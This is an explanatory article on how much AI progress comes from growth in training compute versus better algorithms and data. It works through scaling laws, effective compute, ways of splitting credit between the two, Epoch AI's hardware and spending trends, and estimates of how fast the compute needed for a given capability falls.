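# Does AI progress come mainly from more computing power or from better algorithms, and who profits from the answer?

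## How hardware and algorithms are put on one scale

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have improved partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because better model designs, training methods and data get more out of each unit of that power. Investors and developers want to know which source matters more, because progress from computing power brings money to chip makers and favours the firms that can afford the most chips, while progress from better methods may let a rival that spends less catch up. Governments want to know because export controls on chips and oversight of large training runs become less effective as the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

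Researchers measure computing power by counting arithmetic operations. A new training method has no natural unit, so they measure it by how much extra computing power would have brought the same improvement.

### Training compute and what it buys

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

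Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual estimate. For each token, a prediction costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so another four. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

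Many developers do not publish their training compute, but outsiders can work it out if they know the number of parameters and training tokens. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The formula fits pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from an enormous and varied collection of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which shapes it for reasoning and for particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Extra compute at inference can also raise performance, because a model that writes out intermediate steps before it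 answers can solve harder problems. That improvement looks like better software if the scale counts only training compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also measured what more training compute buys. They trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. The loss fell as a power of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form of such a scaling law:

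L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor and found an α of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The law is fitted to experiments over a limited range, and different experiments give different values of α.

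### The line and its sideways shift

A graph can plot training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Capability can be a score on one test, but most tests become too easy within months or years, so it can also be a composite score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such a composite by placing many models and tests on a single numerical scale. Models that share a training recipe lie roughly on a rising line.

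Better software moves that line to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. Anson Ho, who explained the graph in a 2026 newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the filtering of training data as one example of such an improvement.

The length of the sideways shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques whose benefits showed up on different tests in different units. They start with a model trained with compute C and look at how much the technique improves its performance at the same compute. They then estimate C′, the compute the model would have needed to do that well without the technique. The gain is C′/C, so if the plain model would have needed five times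 the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues could often give only a lower bound for the gain, measured as an equivalent increase in training compute. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimate that GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. That number holds only for those tests. A calculator helps with sums, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything, and they warn that a gain of 5 on one test need not be as useful overall as five times the compute. The gain also depends on which family of models is used for comparison.

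Software progress covers everything that shifts the line to the left, including better data. Algorithmic progress, in the strict sense, is the part that comes from the model's architecture, the training method and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Many researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean all software progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does so, and states that its method cannot distinguish better data from better use of data.

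Most studies measure software progress indirectly. When a newer model performs better than researchers would expect from its compute, they credit the difference to software. An error in the compute estimate therefore causes an error in the software estimate, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues consider compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

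Using a single number for the gain also assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one, so that the gain is the same at every amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace that number with a function of compute, because some innovations help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

### Effective compute and logarithmic shares

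Once algorithmic progress is measured in units of compute, it can be combined with growth in computing power into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early version in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined developers reaching 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 models, with more data and some tuning but no better algorithms. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and they had measured a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called the estimate speculative because it applied the efficiency gain from one image task to the whole field.

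Since the two factors multiply, ordinary percentages mislead. Suppose that compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×. After one year someone might credit compute with 4 parts out of 7, or 57%. After five years the factors are 1,024 and 243, and the same arithmetic credits compute with 81%, although neither pace has changed. Logarithms remove the problem by turning multiplication into addition. Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year, and the share of compute is

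ln 4 / ln 12 ≈ 1.39 / 2.48 ≈ 56%

over one year, five years or any other period. Counting doublings comes to the same thing: a quadrupling is two doublings and a tripling about 1.6, so compute supplies 2 of the 3.6. Logarithms also suit the graph, where equal multiples of compute are equal steps and bring roughly equal gains in capability.

The 4× in the example is close to the 4.1× a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The 3× is much shakier. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3× a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5× and 10× for training as a whole. The 10× is Anson Ho's best guess at Epoch AI, and his 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×. With compute growing 4× a year throughout, the shares come out as follows:

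| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 67% |
| 3× | 12× | 56% |
| 3.5× | 14× | 53% |
| 10× | 40× | 38% |
| 50× | 200× | 26% |

Compute contributes more to progress than algorithms do only if algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly than 4× a year. Serious estimates of that growth rate fall on both sides of 4×, so it is still uncertain whether progress comes mainly from compute.

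### When the order of the changes matters

Logarithmic shares divide the growth of effective compute between hardware and algorithms. Some researchers would rather divide something more tangible, such as the rise in a test score, but then credit is harder to assign because a better algorithm may do little for a small training run and a lot for a big one. Its share of the credit then depends on whether one adds it before or after the extra compute.

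The credit compute gets for an improvement can depend on whether it is counted before or after the algorithm. In an invented example, an old model scores 20 points. With the new amount of compute alone it would score 50, with the new algorithm alone 30, and with both 80. If compute comes first, it adds 30 points and the algorithm adds another 30. If the algorithm comes first, it adds only 10 and compute adds 50. So compute explains either 50% or 83% of the same 60-point rise. The Shapley method, from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Compute gets (30 + 50)/2 = 40 points, or two-thirds of the rise, and the algorithm gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points, or one-third.

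Scores for the mixed cases are harder to get, though in some older fields researchers can simply run them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a study of linear programming, a standard kind of optimization problem, in which researchers ran new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. They found that the hardware had become about 20 times faster and the algorithms about nine times faster. Trying the methods of 2012 with the compute of today's largest training runs would be extremely expensive, so Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers and used it to predict the missing scores. With three factors (compute, data and algorithms), they had six orders to average over.

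Their estimate varied a good deal depending on which two models they compared. They credited algorithms with 71% of the improvement between AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012, and ResNeXt-101. Between AlexNet and BiT-L, they credited algorithms with 41% and compute with 47%.

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models and attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute. The study's figures can also be used to calculate a logarithmic share. Between 2014 and 2023, efficiency improved by a factor of about 22,000 (an extrapolation, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large), while compute grew about a million-fold, which gives compute a 58% share. Both results can be right, because the 60–95% range is a share of the fall in predicted error between chosen pairs of models, while the 58% is a share of the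 growth of effective compute. A percentage quoted without its method could refer to either measure.

### Reaching a new capability and making an old one cheaper

People who disagree about hardware and algorithms are often answering different questions. Some ask what advances the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given time. Others ask about catch-up progress, which is how fast the training compute needed for an existing capability falls. On the graph of capability against training compute, catch-up progress is how far left the line moves each year at a given level of capability. The frontier is the line's upper right-hand end, and it can rise because the line has moved or because someone has used more training compute to go further along it.

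Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, answered both questions from one dataset of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last, while the compute behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, major developers needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the beginning to reach a modest score of 15%, adjusted for guessing. Quoting only the frontier result would make it seem that algorithms hardly matter, while quoting only the other would give the same impression of compute. The data stop early in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains since then have come increasingly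 from post-training and from extra compute at inference.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains part of the difference. It can reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but it needs the stronger model to exist already, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward. A catch-up rate is therefore a poor input to the formula for shares at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16× or 60× a year, depending on how the same data are averaged. At 60×, compute's share would drop to about a quarter, but only if the largest training runs gained as much as the small models that imitate existing ones.

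Catch-up measurements can also miss progress. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, but their count starts with AlexNet and so leaves out whatever it had saved over earlier methods. They suspected that the saving from the first system to reach a given level is often larger than the savings that follow. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to match AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the measured pace of progress can also change by a factor of about ten depending on whether the performance target is easy or difficult.

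*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts hardware and algorithms on one scale by measuring how much performance a dollar buys. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less (the "access effect") and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders got the same improvement on much larger budgets, so they could stay ahead while older capabilities spread. They lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the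 budget can gain almost nothing there.

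## How fast training compute has grown, and what the growth consists of

Training compute for notable AI models has grown about 4.4× a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates last updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models slightly higher, at 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), which means doubling every 5.2 months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, using 5× instead of 4× raises compute's logarithmic share of the growth in effective compute only slightly, from 56% to 59%.

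Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing hardware.) These estimates are based on known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much further xAI scaled up. Data on closed models released since early 2025 are limited, so the 5× trend is less reliable for 2026 than for earlier years.

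### The factors behind the growth

The compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In the Grok 4 estimates, 246 million chip-hours is 8.9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100's peak with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴, the value Epoch AI uses to convert FLOP into dollars, so the chips ran at about 57% of that peak. With 8-bit numbers the peak is twice as high, and the same run would have achieved only about 29% of it.

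Epoch AI measured how fast each factor had grown since 2018 among the models with the most training compute. The last two columns below are calculated from the yearly rates, with the shares measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 13.8× | 38% |
| Running time | 1.53× | 8.4× | 31% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 5.6× | 25% |
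| Share of peak speed achieved | 1.1× | 1.6× | 7% |
| All four together | 4.0× | about 1,040× | 100% |

The 1.1× figure is based on only 22 models, and Epoch AI left it out of its main breakdown. Training compute in this dataset, measured directly, grew 4.17× a year. The product in the table is slightly lower, partly because many models are missing data on at least one factor.

Some of the gain in chip speed comes from lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can multiply numbers faster when they have fewer bits, but each multiplication still counts as one FLOP. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers (1.62× a year) and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers (1.51× a year). For 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, doubling took at least two years (at most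 1.40× a year).

Moving a training run from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the peak speed, but a developer can do this only once. Spread over four years, that doubling equals growth of about 1.19× a year. Memory size and bandwidth have improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which makes it harder to keep the faster chips supplied with data.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

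Faster chips usually cost more, so the table cannot show how much of the growth developers got from better technology and how much they simply paid for. A second breakdown can:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5× a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49× a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2× a year, close to the 5× measured directly. At these rates, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run could buy 4.9 times as much compute for the same money four years later. If its budget also grew 3.5× a year, it would spend $15 billion, 150 times as much, and use about 740 times the compute.

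On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 76% of this growth and better value for money for 24%. The 24% is probably a little low, because Epoch AI's measure of chip performance excludes the gain from lower precision. If developers also gained 1.19× a year by moving to 8-bit numbers, spending would account for 69% of the growth. So roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of "hardware scaling" has come from higher spending, and the rest from better chips.

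Spending growth may have slowed recently. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to track the record cost of a training run, and finds that it rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or only about 2× a year. However, the record includes only runs whose cost outsiders can estimate, and they often lack the information to do this for the newest models.

Chip performance per dollar has improved in jumps. Epoch AI calculated it for 24 kinds of chip, weighted by how much buyers spent on each, and found that it rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The average growth was 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), based on peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads do not reach.

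Suppliers also keep part of the gain from each technical improvement by raising prices. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Different firms profit depending on why training compute grows. When developers spend more, the money goes to companies that sell chips, memory, data-centre equipment and electricity. When a dollar buys more computing, buyers gain first, and the chip maker gains only if they respond by buying more or if it takes sales from a rival. Longer training runs bring chip owners more rent, but a developer can extend a run without anyone making a new chip.

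Firms that design their own chips are in a better position than firms that buy from Nvidia. In Epoch AI's comparison, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. The comparison is favorable to Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's margin. But developers that have to buy from Nvidia do pay that margin, and Google avoids it.

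### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of its GPT models. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released months earlier.

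Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimated that these methods could reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by about a factor of ten. In its illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The estimate is rough because it is based on limited data and the saving varies from test to test.

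That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more compute for each one. It also requires good training data, which takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

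GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant 56 times. Some developers trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat rivals' best models. The 5× trend follows the largest training runs, so for a time it was a poor guide to how much compute the best models used.

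Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would use as much compute as pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

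OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If "largest" refers to compute, the prediction was right. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a post that there were plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next (quoted in PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, 2026).

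A chip count alone gives only a wide range for training compute. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, three months of 16-bit arithmetic would come to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and six months of 8-bit arithmetic to about 3 × 10²⁷. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached roughly the higher figure by September 2026, and the lower figure is well short of that. So Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4, but it is unclear whether the old pace has returned.

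### What could slow further growth

Running time may be the first of the factors to stop growing. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T has to start with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT). What the run achieves is then proportional to

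T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35×. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens it: at 10× a year, the same formula gives 4.6 months.

Training runs of frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If running time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

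There are enough chips for much larger training runs. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If it ran as efficiently as the Grok 4 training run, it could repeat that run in a week and perform about 13 times as many operations in three months. But a run that used the whole data centre for three months would leave no capacity there for serving customers or running experiments.

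Electricity supply has not yet stopped this expansion, but it has to grow too. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power can grow more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so developers must commit to it long before they know what the next model will need. Epoch AI estimates that the site Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion.

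The bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, according to a March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The supply of processors was not the constraint. Bengio and colleagues name energy and training data as bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

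The financial limit may matter most, because spending has supplied most of the growth. Developers have so far expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total.

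By 2029, sustaining 4× annual growth in training compute would be extremely expensive. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and was using up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies making it. If chips kept improving by 1.49× a year, investment would have to grow about 2.7× a year to sustain 4× growth in compute. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers growth on that scale feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If investment levelled off instead, the world's stock of computing power would still grow for some years as new chips arrived, but the compute that a fixed budget buys for a training run would grow only as chips improved, at about 1.5× a year.

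## How much less compute the same result needs each year

If developers stop raising their training budgets, better software becomes the main way to get more out of a training run. Researchers have mostly measured how fast software improves by studying models already released. Some choose a level of capability and track the least training compute needed to reach it over time. Others fit an equation relating capability to compute and release date, and calculate the rate of improvement from that.

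With both methods, the compute needed for a given result usually falls several-fold each year, but the estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3× to 60× a year. At 3×, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. At 60×, it would take about 5 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in two weeks. A law that covers only training runs above a compute threshold would work for a while at 3×, but hardly at all at 60×.

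### Following the cheapest model at one level

To use the fixed-level method, a researcher picks a capability level, such as a score of 50 on some index, and lists every model that reaches it, with its release date and training compute. A model stays on the list only if it used less compute than every earlier one. The researcher then plots the remaining models' compute on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line falls from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ in eighteen months, the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of 10^(1/1.5) ≈ 4.6 each year.

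Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by retraining well-known open-source image classifiers and counting how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Over the seven years to 2019, efficiency improved by about 1.7× a year, so the compute needed halved every 15 to 16 months. Ho and colleagues cite another of Hernandez and Brown's comparisons, in which a 2017 transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. That is an improvement of nearly 4× a year.

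For language models released between 2023 and 2025, the fixed-level method gives much faster rates. Aaron Scher produced MIRI's estimates of 16× and 60× a year, measuring capability with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten tests. He drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index and got rates from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The 16× is the median of these rates, and the 60× is their average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgment.

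The 30,000× figure comes from the level of 45 points. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. This was because Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute for its capability, not because software had improved tenfold in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, lowers the weighted average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.

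Errors in the compute estimates also tend to raise the estimated rate. The line runs through the models that used the least compute, so a model whose compute was underestimated is likely to end up on it, while one whose compute was overestimated usually drops out. Scher got rates as high as 200× before correcting a few such errors.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used the same approach with their own capability scale. They found rates from 2× to 400× a year across ten overlapping bands of capability, with a median of about 10×. They considered these rates less reliable than their main estimate because they fitted each line to so few models.

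Comparing just two models avoids the need to fit a trend line, but the result depends heavily on which two are chosen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's older models to calculate that the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of 2–5 each year.

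Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series and found that the newer one, which came seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it costs more to run even though it is smaller, which offsets some of the saving in training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay sceptical of the fast estimates, compares two training runs seven years apart. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of roughly six to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold gain comes to about 1.9× a year, but part of it comes from getting more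 work out of each chip, which does not reduce the number of FLOP needed. However, GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, and some innovations help much more in large training runs.

### Fitting an equation to many models

The statistical method can use models of every size and capability, including those that set no record. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) introduced it for image recognition in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, using a dataset of over a hundred models. They report that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4 to 25 months, or from 8× down to 1.4× a year.

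In 2024, Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They started with a scaling law that separates the size of a model from the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that software progress makes each parameter and each token count for more every year:

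effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates of efficiency. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at g_N + g_D even if model size and the amount of text stay the same. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

The growth rates are inferred indirectly, by comparing models. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows how much the loss falls as N and D increase, and comparing models of similar size from different years shows how much it falls with time alone. Dividing the second effect by the first converts the yearly gain into an equivalent increase in N or D. For example, if a year of progress lowered the loss as much as tripling the training text, data efficiency would be growing 3× a year.

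Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models that had been tested on text from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection used in language research. They could find the loss, release date, number of parameters and amount of training text for 231 of them. They used at most three models from any one paper. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E because they could not estimate it well.

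In the first version of the study, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, which is a 2.7× reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3× down to 1.8× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly this range, as 2–6×. In the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, their preferred equation gave a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year. The widely quoted figure of 3× a year comes from pooling several versions of the equation, which gave a halving time of 7.5 months.

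Small differences in the halving time make a large difference to the total gain over many years. If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, the gain between 2014 and 2023 is 22,000-fold. With a halving time of 8.4 months it would be about 7,400-fold, and with 6.1 months about 210,000-fold. Experiments that remove one innovation at a time have since suggested that most of the gain appears only in large training runs.

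The fitted equation also lets the researchers divide the fall in loss between compute and algorithms, using the Shapley method. The split changed over time:

| Models compared | Share from compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to improved recurrent network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
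| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

Compute here means more parameters and more text together. Ho and colleagues did not think that algorithmic progress had slowed down. When they let its pace change at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020, it came out faster afterwards, though usually only slightly. Algorithms' share of progress fell because developers had begun to increase compute so quickly. The transformer improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have, which is nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average pace, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 46.

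### Estimating the value of compute within one family

A fit of this kind gives little information about whether compute or software lowered the loss if nearly every model with better software also has more compute. In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the researchers said that models with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help a lot. Training such models specially creates another problem, because methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale.

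Ho and colleagues found another way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first gave 179 models a capability score C, based on 1,324 results from 38 tests. Each test has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. They then related capability to training compute F:

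C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the software. On the graph of capability against compute, a higher b shifts the line up, or equivalently to the left.

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2. Models in a family share algorithms and data, so any difference in capability between them should come from compute. Averaged over three Llama families, k was 0.168, which means ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

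With k known, they could calculate b for every other model with a compute estimate. Among models at the frontier, excluding those trained by distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. To express this rise as a saving of compute, hold C constant and ask how far F can fall when b increases by 0.297. The compute needed falls by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6× a year. Software alone would then add 0.3 to capability each year with no increase in compute.

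This number depends heavily on k, and so on which models the researchers use to estimate it:

| How k was estimated | k | Less compute needed each year (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama family | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) |
| All models together, ignoring their dates | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) |
| All models together, fitting compute and date at once | 0.12 | 20× (7–40×) |

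(The last value of k follows from the other results of that fit.)

The sensitivity is easier to see with the formula rearranged. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total. Suppose that compute grew 4.4× a year, Epoch AI's rate for notable models. The growth rate of efficiency is then

0.55 / k − ln 4.4

With k at 0.168, this is 3.27 − 1.48 = 1.79, and e^1.79 gives 6.0× a year. With k at 0.12 it is 3.10, which gives 22× a year, and with k at 0.20 it is 1.27, which gives 3.6×. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so more of the rise must come from software, and each unit of capability corresponds to more compute. Both effects raise the estimate, and the exponential magnifies them.

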